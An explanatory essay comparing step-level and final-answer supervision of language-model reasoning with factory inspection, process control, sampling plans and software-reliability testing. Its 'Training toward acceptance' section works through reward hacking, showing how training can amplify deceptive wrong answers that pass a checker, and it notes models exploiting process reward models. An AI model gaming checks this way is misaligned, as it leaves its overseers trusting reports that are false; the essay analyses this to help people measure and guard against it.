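# Supervising a model's reasoning steps or its final answers: what quality engineering shows

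## What do step supervision, inspection and process control mean?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text so far. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer training or checking such a model can judge only the final answer or every step leading to it. Manufacturers have long faced a similar choice between inspecting finished goods to remove the bad ones and working on the machines and methods that make the goods. Quality engineering grew up around that choice, and we can use its definitions and long record to test what judging a model's reasoning can assure. However, the two fields mean different things by "process".

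### Judging the answer and judging the steps

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, as is a continuation that the model writes from a half-finished solution. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists delayed consequences among the subject's recurring problems. They are common in long reasoning, where a mistake in line three may have no effect until line forty.

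Outcome supervision means training a model or selecting its outputs using judgments of the final result only. Step-level supervision, which researchers usually call process supervision, uses judgments of the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared them on harder mathematics.

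A step is one unit of reasoning that someone can judge separately, and what counts as a unit is a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, so each line was a step. For an agent (a model that takes actions such as running code), *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) treats as one step a piece of reasoning, the action that follows and the result of that action.

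Studies also differ in what they count as a wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first "major mistake", which covered false statements and any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. A true statement that leads to a dead end is therefore a mistake under Uesato's rule but not under the *Weakest Link* definition. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers a "neutral" option for steps that are valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading.

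People cannot read every attempt in a training run, so developers train a second model to score the attempts. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is right, while a process reward model scores each step. The two differ more in their training labels than in where they give scores. Both of Uesato and colleagues' reward models made a prediction after every step, but the outcome model was trained to predict whether the attempt would end in the reference answer, and the process model whether the steps so far were correct. Labeling steps by hand takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels from people, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that need less human labeling, in which formal tools check the steps or an automated search finds the first error.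 It also describes a hybrid that scores both the correctness of the work so far and its chance of future success.

### A right answer from two wrong steps

A small invented problem shows what each kind of supervision responds to. A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does the baker need? Suppose a model writes:

1. 6 × 14 = 74, so the baker made 74 rolls.
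2. 74 − 30 = 54, so 54 rolls remain.
3. 54 ÷ 9 = 6, so the baker needs 6 bags.

The final answer of six is correct, but lines 1 and 2 each contain an error. Line 1 should give 84 for 6 × 14, not 74, and line 2 should give 44 for 74 − 30, not 54. The two errors cancel because the first is ten rolls too low and the second is ten too high.

Grading by the answer gives this solution full marks, and an outcome reward model trained on it learns from the label "correct". Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in automatic grading. A step judge's verdicts depend on the labelling rule. Judged separately, lines 1 and 2 are wrong and line 3 is right. Lightman's annotators would mark line 1 as wrong and stop there, because the team chose to supervise only up to the first mistake. Uesato's rule labels all three lines "incorrect", because the steps so far contain an error from line 1 onward. *The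 Weakest Link Tells It All* defends that rule by arguing that later steps inherit the error, so their own correctness is ill-defined.

A label based on the chance of eventual success would differ again. It would be low after line 1, because most continuations would end at a wrong number. It would rise after line 2, even though that line is the model's second false statement, because the written total of 54 happens to be the true figure and nearly any competent continuation would reach 6.

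Real models do sometimes reach correct answers through faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues print an example, chosen for being bad, about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. Their model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but it got there through the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to match the expected answer. In others, it corrected itself in a later step.

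A reasoning error does not always break the argument, so that figure should not be read as the share of flawed solutions that hide a broken argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted 24 cases in which a correct answer accompanied a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not invalidate the conclusion. Only two left the correct answer without a valid argument. A grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell those two cases from the harmless ones, because the answer is correct in all of them.

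### How errors accumulate over many steps

If a solution has *n* steps, each correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then all the steps are correct with probability $p^n$. A model that errs once in 100 steps therefore writes a flawless 100-step solution about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). To do so 90% of the time, it would have to err only about once in 950 steps. The same arithmetic applies to a production line with 100 stations.

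Independence is a strong assumption. Correlated errors are errors that several steps, attempts or checks share, so that repetition does not remove them. Suppose the model misunderstands one problem in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other ninety-nine. Each step is still right 99% of the time, and yet 99% of the chains are now flawless. The catch is the hundredth problem, where sampling a fresh solution, or asking a checker with the same misunderstanding, achieves nothing. (The multiplication needs no independence if each number is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. Then it is simply the chain rule of probability.)

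Lightman and colleagues use this product to score whole solutions. They multiply the process reward model's probabilities for the steps and interpret the result as the probability that all the steps are correct. If such a model gave the baker's three lines 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the solution would score 0.009. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* names the sum and the mean as typical alternatives, and the choice matters for long chains. If 99 of 100 steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the mean is 0.98, barely lower than if every step had scored 0.99, but the product drops from 0.37 to less than 0.004. However, the product also penalizes length. An argument in ten steps at 0.99 each scores 0.90, while the same argument written out in twenty such steps scores 0.82.

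### Inspection and process control in a factory

The American Society for Quality's *Quality Glossary* defines inspection as measuring, examining or testing a product and comparing the results with the requirements. Final inspection checks finished items to decide whether to accept, reject or rework them. Inspectors may check every item or only a sample from each lot. In-process inspection examines items between the stages of production. Practitioners call a defect that passes inspection an escape. The US rule for aircraft manufacturers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality system* (2013), requires procedures for "quality escapes", which are products that have left the quality system and do not conform to it or to the design.

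Process control means measuring and adjusting the causes of quality to prevent defects. The textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* traces its statistical form to Walter Shewhart, a physicist whom Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, assigned to work on its inspection data in 1924. Shewhart concluded that records of past inspections were of little use for predicting future output, so he developed the control chart. Workers take samples during production, calculate limits from the variation expected from chance alone, and stop and adjust the process when a sample falls outside them. They use the samples mainly to judge whether the machine is working properly.

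Regulators treat inspection and process control as separate duties, and the aviation rule lists them in separate clauses. *Process Validation* (2011), guidance for drug makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says manufacturers cannot adequately assure quality "merely by in-process and finished-product inspection or testing" and must control each step of manufacturing. The FDA thus groups checks between stages with checks at the end, and considers neither enough. The third of the statistician W. Edwards Deming's 14 points for managers had made a related demand, to cease dependence on inspection.

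Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, divided inspections more finely in his 1986 book *Zero Quality Control*, classifying them by what they lead to. Judgment inspection only sorts acceptable products from defective ones. Informative inspection reports a defect to the operation that caused it, so that someone can change the operation. Source inspection looks for errors, or the conditions that make them likely, before any defect exists.

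Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial*, give an example from General Motors. A machine welded nuts to a metal panel, out of the operator's sight, and when the feed jammed it ran its cycle without a nut. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car was welded together and a bolt had nothing to screw into. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that current flowed only when a nut was there to conduct it, and the machine did not run without that current. This check is source inspection, whereas Grout and Downs class the control chart as informative inspection because it works from output that already exists. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* (2017), a summary of Shingo's argument, describes informative inspection as a long route to improvement, which runs from a defect through feedback and study to action on its causes, and source inspection as a short route, which corrects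 the error before it causes a defect. Process control in the broad sense includes both kinds of inspection.

Shingo's categories do not depend on where the inspector stands. An inspector halfway down the line who scraps a bad part is doing judgment inspection. If the same inspector tells the previous station what went wrong, and the station changes its settings, that is informative inspection.

### Three uses of a check on a model

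Developers use scores of a model's output in three ways, all of which appear in the survey by Zheng and colleagues. They can have the model make many attempts and keep the one with the best score, a method called best-of-N. They can turn the scores into rewards during training. Or they can score a solution while the model is still writing it, and use the score to decide whether to stop the run, back up or choose a different continuation.

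| Use of the check | What the verdict changes | Place in Shingo's division |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting among finished attempts | Which attempt the user receives | Judgment inspection |
| Rewarding during training | The weights, and so all later attempts | Informative inspection |
| Stopping or correcting a run | The rest of that one attempt | Source inspection for the answer; judgment inspection for the step |

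Correcting a run under way is hard to classify in Shingo's scheme because it depends on what counts as the defect. He held that errors do not turn into defects if someone acts at the error stage. If the defect is a wrong final answer, then replacing a bad step before the model builds on it is prevention. But if the bad step is itself the defect, the checker only rejects it after the model has written it and asks for another version. This doesn't stop the model from writing the same bad step on the next problem. Toyota's practice of jidohka, or stopping the production line at a defect, goes further. As ASQ describes it, the workers make no more items until they have found and corrected the cause.

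The closest equivalent to the weld-nut circuit in these experiments is a calculator. Uesato and colleagues let their model use one for arithmetic, which prevented errors like 6 × 14 = 74 whenever the model used it.

### Checking steps is not yet controlling the process

In a factory, "the process" is the machines and methods, which stay in place from one item to the next. A chain of thought belongs to a single solution, as the stages of work on one car door belong to that door, so even judging every line of it is in-process inspection of one item. A model's weights, and the data and rewards that shaped them, are the counterpart of the machines and methods because they persist between attempts. Step-level supervision becomes process control only when its judgments change those weights, data or rewards.

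By this test, the experiment of Lightman and colleagues was not process control. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, deliberately did no reinforcement learning on it, and used their reward models to pick the best of many finished attempts. The 800,000 step labels improved the inspection but not the process that produced the solutions. One method that Uesato and colleagues tried was process control. At each step the model proposed 96 candidates and the process reward model picked one, until the solution reached a final answer or 15 steps. That selection alone would be inspection with rework, but the team then trained the model on the resulting solutions, so its later attempts came from changed weights.

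Step-level supervision is less like process control than the name "process supervision" suggests. Rewarding final answers also changes the model's weights, so outcome supervision in training is a form of informative inspection too, with feedback that starts from the finished product. Step judgments add the location of the fault. A weight update is not process control as the FDA understands it, because the agency expects manufacturers to understand the sources of variation and their effect on the product. An update makes a bad step less likely without anyone learning why the model wrote it. A developer who traced a run of wrong steps to a batch of mislabelled training data, and removed the batch, would be much closer to what Shewhart meant by control.

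Checking a written reasoning step also differs from gauging a car door, because the gauge measures the door itself, while the step may not correspond to the computation that led to the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does. When faithfulness is low, checking steps is closer to checking the paperwork that travels with a part than to measuring the part. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activity.

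### What a guarantee could be about

Here, a guarantee is a bound on an error rate that holds under stated assumptions. A guarantee about answers might be that at most 2% of those that pass the check are wrong, provided that new problems resemble the ones in the test. A guarantee about reasoning might be that at most 2% of the solutions that pass contain a wrong step. The baker's solution counts as a success under the first and as an escape under the second. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues measured answer errors and reasoning errors separately. Their "trace error rate" counts flawed reasoning only among solutions with correct final answers, because an easy check of the answer misses those errors.

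A guarantee could also cover behaviour in new situations, which is harder because nobody has inspected those items. Shewhart had the same difficulty with inspection records, and resolving it requires evidence about the process that produces the items. The FDA defines process validation as collecting evidence that a process can consistently deliver a quality product, and it expects manufacturers to keep the process capable of this as materials, equipment and staff change. A deployed model's weights may stay fixed, but the requests it receives can vary far more than batches of an ingredient do.

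Training can weaken any of these guarantees, because a model in training adapts to whatever scores it, unlike steel measured with a gauge. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not want. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the form that affects step scores, in which a model exploits spurious patterns in the reward model without reasoning any better. A checker's error rate measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards.

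Finally, a method that gives a stronger guarantee may carry an alignment tax, which is the capability, money or speed lost by using a safer method instead of a less safe one. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) warns that any alignment tax may hinder the adoption of safer methods, because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model they have.

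## How much can checking the finished product guarantee?

Checking every finished item takes time and money, so manufacturers often check a sample and judge the rest by it. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers in the Bell telephone system, worked out what a buyer can safely conclude from a sample. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to limit how much defective material gets through at the least inspection expense. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) provided tables for everyday use.

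### Acceptance sampling

A lot is a group of items from a common source that a producer offers for inspection together. The inspector draws *n* items at random and counts the defective ones. If the count is no higher than the acceptance number *c*, the lot passes. Otherwise, the inspector examines the rest of the lot and corrects or replaces each defective item.

The operating characteristic curve gives the chance that a lot passes for each possible level of quality. If a share *d* of the lot is defective and the sample is a small part of the lot, the chance is

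$$P_{\text{pass}} = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} d^k (1-d)^{n-k}.$$

In a plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 0, a single defect in the sample fails the lot, and the formula reduces to $(1-d)^{50}$. A lot with 2% defects passes this plan about 36% of the time, so a clean sample is less reassuring than it may sound.

| Defective share of the lot | Chance that the lot passes | Average defective share after inspection |
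|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 0.39% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.73% |
| 4.5% | 10% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

(The last column assumes large lots, and full inspection and repair of every lot that fails.)

Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with the highest defect rate the buyer will tolerate. Dodge and Romig set it at 10%, which is our plan's chance of accepting a lot with 4.5% defects. A buyer who wanted the same protection against lots with 2% defects would need a sample of 114 items with no defects. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot that meets the producer's normal quality. If 0.45% of the producer's items are normally defective, our plan rejects about one lot in five.

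Allowing a few defects in a larger sample can reduce both the producer's risk and the total work. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, each lot contains 1,000 pieces, the buyer tolerates 3% defects and the producer normally has 0.45%. With a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, 29% of normal lots fail, and the inspector examines an average of 340 pieces per lot. With a sample of 170 and two defects allowed, the buyer has the same protection, but only 4% of normal lots fail and the average falls to 205 pieces.

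The last column of the table shows the average outgoing quality, which is the share of items still defective after inspection and repair, averaged over many lots. Under this plan it never exceeds about 0.73%. It reaches that peak when about 2% of incoming items are defective, then falls as incoming quality gets worse, because the inspector ends up sorting nearly every lot by hand. This is a strong guarantee because it assumes nothing about the producer, but it depends entirely on the sorting. If every lot had 2% defects and the inspector threw away the lots that failed instead of sorting them, the lots that passed would still have 2% defects.

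For a language model, the closest equivalent to an inspection lot is a set of answers that one fixed version gives to one kind of request. A developer who spot-checks such a set, discards it and has the same model write another is like the inspector who throws lots away. A sample supports a claim about the set, not about the particular answer a user receives. Dodge and Romig state that their tables are for cases where the inspector does not need to make sure each piece conforms.

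### Rare failures need a great many trials

If a system fails independently on a share *r* of its trials, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is $(1-r)^n$, which is close to $e^{-rn}$ when *r* is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 50 clean items above show only that the defect rate is probably below 6%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials.

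Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen at most 5% of the time. This isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the system's real use. A developer might make a test of 30,000 arithmetic problems by changing the numbers in 300 templates. If the model gets either all or none of each template's problems right, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and a perfect score bounds the failure rate over templates at 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative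 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report from that line of work that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

### Software that lives depend on

One failure in 10,000 is far too many for an aircraft's flight controls. The usual requirement for life-critical systems is a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets this requirement. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

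They also reject two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In data they reanalyzed from one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

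The other is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers' mistakes come from human reasoning, and separate teams may make the same ones. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Testing also can't rule out rarer shared failures, because a pair of versions that fails together once in ten million hours would probably run for a hundred years without doing so. The same objection applies to taking a majority vote among several attempts by one language model.

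Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to expect a failure at the one-in-a-billion level. A language model that answers separate questions is more like such a system than a flight computer is, and a developer can run many copies at once, so thirty thousand trials is a modest number. The difficulty is then in checking whether each answer is correct, which, as Butler and Finelli point out, often takes longer than producing it.

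The main reply to their argument is that testers seldom start with no knowledge of the system. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how prior confidence changes the amount of testing a self-driving car needs. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3/*n* rule, a car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. If engineers have good grounds, before any road test, to be 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough, even under the least favorable assumptions compatible with that belief. If they are only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles.

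In this reply, the saving comes from prior confidence, which has to rest on evidence about how engineers designed and verified the car, for example a simple safety subsystem that they can check by conventional methods. This evidence about the process replaces 206 million miles of testing the result. Zhao and colleagues also concede that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. On a NASA page he curated, Butler drew the more drastic conclusion that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

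Updating a product requires still more testing. Suppose the first version of a car has completed its 69 million miles, and the engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no less safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the engineers are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. Developers of language models change the weights far more often than carmakers change a car, and each change makes it unclear how much of the old test record still applies.

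### Inspectors miss defects and reject good items

The discussion so far has assumed that the inspector makes no mistakes. Dodge and Romig assumed an inspection that "never overlooks a defect". *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) reports that the standards still make this assumption.

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They caught 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but also rejected 35% of the good ones. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for all but the simplest inspection tasks, with misses much more common than false alarms.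 It also reports that people cannot detect defects effectively once only one item in a million is defective, and that manufacturers at that level look for the precursors of defects instead.

What does a check of this quality leave behind? Let *s* be the share of defective items that it catches and *f* the share of good items that it wrongly rejects. Of all the items that arrive, a share $d(1-s)$ is defective and passes, while $(1-d)(1-f)$ is good and passes. The defective share among the items that pass is therefore

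$$\frac{d(1-s)}{d(1-s)+(1-d)(1-f)}.$$

If 2% of parts were defective, inspectors as accurate as See's would reduce that share to 0.47%. They would reject 36% of all parts, and about 95% of the rejected parts would be good. The check multiplies the odds that a part is defective by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, where $s$ is the share of defective parts rejected and $f$ is the share of good parts rejected. For See's inspectors, this factor is 0.23. For a given $s$, rejecting more good parts therefore raises the defect rate among accepted parts, as well as wasting material. If a check rejects good and defective parts at the same rate, the defect rate stays the same, however strict the check is.

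The same errors distort a sampling plan. The plan's limit applies to the apparent defect share, which *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) defines as the defects caught plus the good items wrongly rejected, or $ds + (1-d)f$. Under our plan, an inspector who misses 15% of defects and never raises a false alarm passes the lot with 2% defects 42% of the time, up from 36% with perfect inspection. An inspector who wrongly rejects 1% of good items fails a flawless lot about 40% of the time. Both errors flatten the operating characteristic curve, so the plan separates good lots from bad ones less well.

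A second inspector helps less than one might expect, because some defects are hard for everyone to see. See presented preliminary results on the inspection of rolled foil tabs in which accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of one type of defect and 10% of another, and the two types are equally common. One inspector would miss half of all defects. Two would together miss 41%, nearly all of them of the harder type, rather than the 25% they would miss if their misses were unrelated.

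### How many accepted answers are wrong

The same calculation applies to a model's final answers. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *q* the chance that it is wrong but passes, and assume that the check accepts every correct answer. Then a share

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

of the accepted answers is wrong. Everything now depends on how hard the problems are. Take a check that catches 95% of wrong answers. On problems that the model solves 60% of the time, *q* is 2% and about 3% of accepted answers are wrong. On problems that it solves 1% of the time, *q* is nearly 5%, and 83% of accepted answers are wrong. The checker is no worse in the second case. It just has far more wrong answers to stop and hardly any right ones to let through. A checker's accuracy is therefore not enough to tell a developer how far to trust what it accepts.

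Retrying until an answer passes does not make accepted answers more reliable. On any one problem, the first accepted answer is wrong with probability $q/(p+q)$, however many attempts it takes. Across a mixed set of problems, retrying can greatly increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model solves each of 90 problems nine times in ten, and its wrong answers to them never pass the check. It never solves another 10 problems, but one in twenty of its attempts at them passes. With one attempt per problem, about 81 right answers and half a wrong one pass on average, so 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, all 100 problems end in an accepted answer, including the 10 the model cannot solve, so 10% of accepted answers are wrong.

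### Training toward acceptance

The formula treats *q* as a fixed number, which is reasonable for machined parts. Sampling inspection does influence producers. Dodge and Romig report that the cost of sorting failed lots pushed the makers of telephone equipment to control their processes. Their limit on average outgoing quality holds for any producer defect rate *d*, but not if the inspector's miss rate rises.

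Reward hacking can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. In a simplified example, a model answers in two ways. In 99% of attempts, it works on the problem and gets it right 60% of the time, and the check catches all its errors. In the other 1%, it writes a deceptive wrong answer that the check accepts 90% of the time. At the start, 1.5% of accepted answers are wrong. The developer then repeatedly trains the model to imitate its accepted attempts, so each way of answering grows in proportion to how often it passes. The odds of a deceptive attempt rise by half each round. After 20 rounds, 97% of attempts are deceptive and 98% of accepted answers are wrong. The acceptance rate has also risen from 60% to 89%, so a chart of training progress would appear to show success.

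Real training doesn't have to go this way. Practice also improves honest problem-solving, and if honest work starts to pass the check more often than the trick does, the same training pressure eliminates the trick. Training also can't reward a trick the model never produces. But the developer can't tell from the acceptance rate which case applies.

A remedy is to audit the accepted answers with a better, slower check that is not used in training. The 3/*n* rule determines how many answers to check. If a reliable expert finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen accepted answers, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all accepted answers are wrong. If the developer then trains the model on the expert's verdicts, the model is being trained to satisfy that expert, so the next audit needs a different one.

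### Where checking the answer is strong

All of these difficulties come from three sources: judging many items by a few, letting wrong ones pass, and a model that learns which wrong ones pass. A test that is both exact and quick removes all three. Suppose the task is to split 8,051 into two smaller whole factors. Anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying. The test is quick enough for the developer to apply it to every answer. Because no wrong answer passes, *q* is zero, and so is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts. Retrying is then harmless, and training the model to get its answers accepted trains it to give correct ones. An accepted answer is correct whether the model found the factors by sound reasoning or by luck.

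The test must also be repeatable. Anyone can repeat a multiplication and get the same result, and doing so uses nothing up. A sterility test destroys the vial of medicine being tested, so the maker cannot test the vials it sells.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test measures exactly the property the user wants. Programming tasks often meet it only partly. Running a program on test inputs is easy, repeatable and exact for those inputs, but the user wants the program to work on all the others too. The tests are a sample of the possible inputs, so the 3/*n* bound now applies to the inputs of a single program. If the model can work out which inputs the developer will use, the sample is no longer random and the bound fails. Sorting programs avoid this problem because a short routine can check after every run that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This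 check is exact for each result, so the user no longer has to trust the sorting program.

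## What happened when industries moved from final inspection to process control?

Few manufactured goods can be tested as exactly and quickly as a sorted list, so manufacturers had good reason to work on the process too. Many did, in Japan from about 1950 and in American car companies in the 1980s. Defects usually fell, but it is hard to tell how much process control contributed, because companies and regulators tended to change several other things at once.

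### Control charts and the two kinds of cause

Suppose 20 workers do the same job and each makes 500 parts a week. Between them they produce 200 defective parts, which is 2% of the total and an average of ten per worker. Some workers will have more than ten and some fewer, even if they all work equally well. If each part has an independent 2% chance of being defective, the standard deviation of a worker's weekly count is

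$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 3.1.$$

Shewhart set the limits of his control chart three standard deviations above and below the average, which here means 0.6 and 19.4. A worker with 17 defective parts is within the limits, so the supervisor has no good reason to treat that worker differently from one with 4. A worker with 24 is outside them, so the supervisor has good reason to find out why.

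The limits are calculated from the process's own data, not the customer's specification, so a process can stay within them and still fail to meet the specification. They also produce false alarms and miss real changes. A worker whose true defect rate is still 2% will have 20 or more defective parts in about three weeks out of a thousand, so a group of 20 workers will have a false alarm about once every 16 weeks. A worker whose true rate has doubled to 4% will stay within the limits in nearly half of all weeks.

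The 20 workers and their 2% come from Deming's *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971); the 500 parts are invented. Deming distinguished special causes, which affect a particular worker or machine and often come and go, from common causes, which belong to the system and affect everyone. Workers cannot remove common causes such as poor light, unsuitable materials and badly set machines. All 20 workers were within the limits, so he concluded that the process was capable of 2% and that only management could improve on it.

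Deming also describes a woman who stencilled the figures onto instrument dials for 100 other workers. The plant manager rightly insisted that she was skilled and that every dial she spoiled could have been good. But her weekly count of spoiled dials was stable, which Deming took to mean that she could not lower it. The manager could accept the rate or redesign the operation. A language model with fixed weights is in a similar position if it gets a steady share of some kind of problem wrong.

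### The funnel experiment

Managers who mistake common causes for special ones can make a process worse by correcting it. Huehn describes Deming's demonstration of this in *Statistical Process Control according to W. Edwards Deming*. Deming held a funnel over a target on a sheet of paper, dropped a ball through it many times and marked where each ball landed. When he left the funnel alone, the marks formed a small circular cluster. When he moved it after every drop to compensate for the miss, the results got worse.

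The simplest rule is to move the funnel from where it is by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. Take one dimension, measure from the target, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the random scatter of drop $t$, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the funnel is at $m_t$, the ball lands at $m_t + \varepsilon_t$. Moving the funnel back by that whole amount puts it at $-\varepsilon_t$, and the next ball lands at

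$$y_{t+1} = \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t.$$

The variance of this is $2\sigma^2$, twice what it would have been without the correction. (Huehn puts the cluster at around 30% larger in area. If the drops are independent, the area doubles and the width grows by 41%.)

Two other rules do more damage. The first is to place the funnel as far beyond the target as the last ball fell short of it, ignoring where the funnel was before. The misses then swing from side to side and keep growing. The second is to aim at the spot where the last ball landed, which makes the marks wander off across the paper. Under both rules the variance grows by $\sigma^2$ with every drop. Huehn compares the second rule to machine operators each training their successor without a common textbook.

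Training a model on noisy judgments also means adjusting a process after imperfect results, since a judge will sometimes mark a good step as bad. But training procedures make small corrections. If the funnel moves by only a fraction $g$ of each miss, the variance settles at

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2-g},$$

which is double at $g = 1$ but only 5% above the minimum at $g = 0.1$. They also average over many results. Someone who waits for $n$ drops and corrects for their average miss adds only $\sigma^2/n$, or 1% for a batch of 100. A model has billions of weights where the funnel has one position, so these formulas indicate the direction of the effect more than its size. Still, they suggest that random mistakes by the judge mostly cancel out. The price is speed: at $g = 0.1$, it takes about seven results to remove half of a real error.

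Deming's funnel also differs from a model in training because it starts over the target, so leaving it alone is the best policy. The model starts far from where the developer wants it and would learn nothing if left alone.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judgments share. If every pair of judgments in a batch has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average never falls below a tenth of the variance of a single judgment, however large the batch. If the judge always marks some valid shortcut as a mistake, the average is wrong too, and training steadily moves the model toward the wrong target. The funnel's lesson applies more directly to developers than to training algorithms. A developer who rewrites a model's standing instructions after every complaint is making a full correction for a single result.

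### Deming's third point

*Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012) gives Deming's third point as "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." The remedy is to build quality into the product in the first place. Iowa State University's *Deming's 14 Points* puts this more technically, saying that managers should depend on process control through statistical techniques.

Deming wanted step-by-step quality assurance, which he thought only management could provide, and he didn't object to checks between stages. He complained that a worker who receives a defective part will pass on a defective product however well they do their own job, and he called the multiplied effect of such parts "astounding".

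There is better evidence for the third point's claim that companies that rely on inspection get poor quality than for its claim that companies that control their processes get good quality.

### Air conditioners, missiles and cars

In 1983 David Garvin of Harvard Business School compared American and Japanese makers of room air conditioners. According to Flower (1990), who interviewed him, Garvin identified which plants made the best products, then examined every step of manufacturing to find the differences that mattered. He used hundreds of questionnaires, plant tours and interviews with everyone from line supervisors to chief executives.

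The Christian Science Monitor's *The quality gap* reports that American assembly lines averaged 70 defects for every one on a Japanese line, and that American units needed 17 service calls in their first year for every one on a Japanese unit. If service calls reflected only the defects that left the factory, American plants would have let through a share of their defects about a quarter the size of the Japanese share, but they made so many more defects that their customers still needed far more service calls. This estimate is rough, because some calls result from design faults, which aren't counted on the assembly line.

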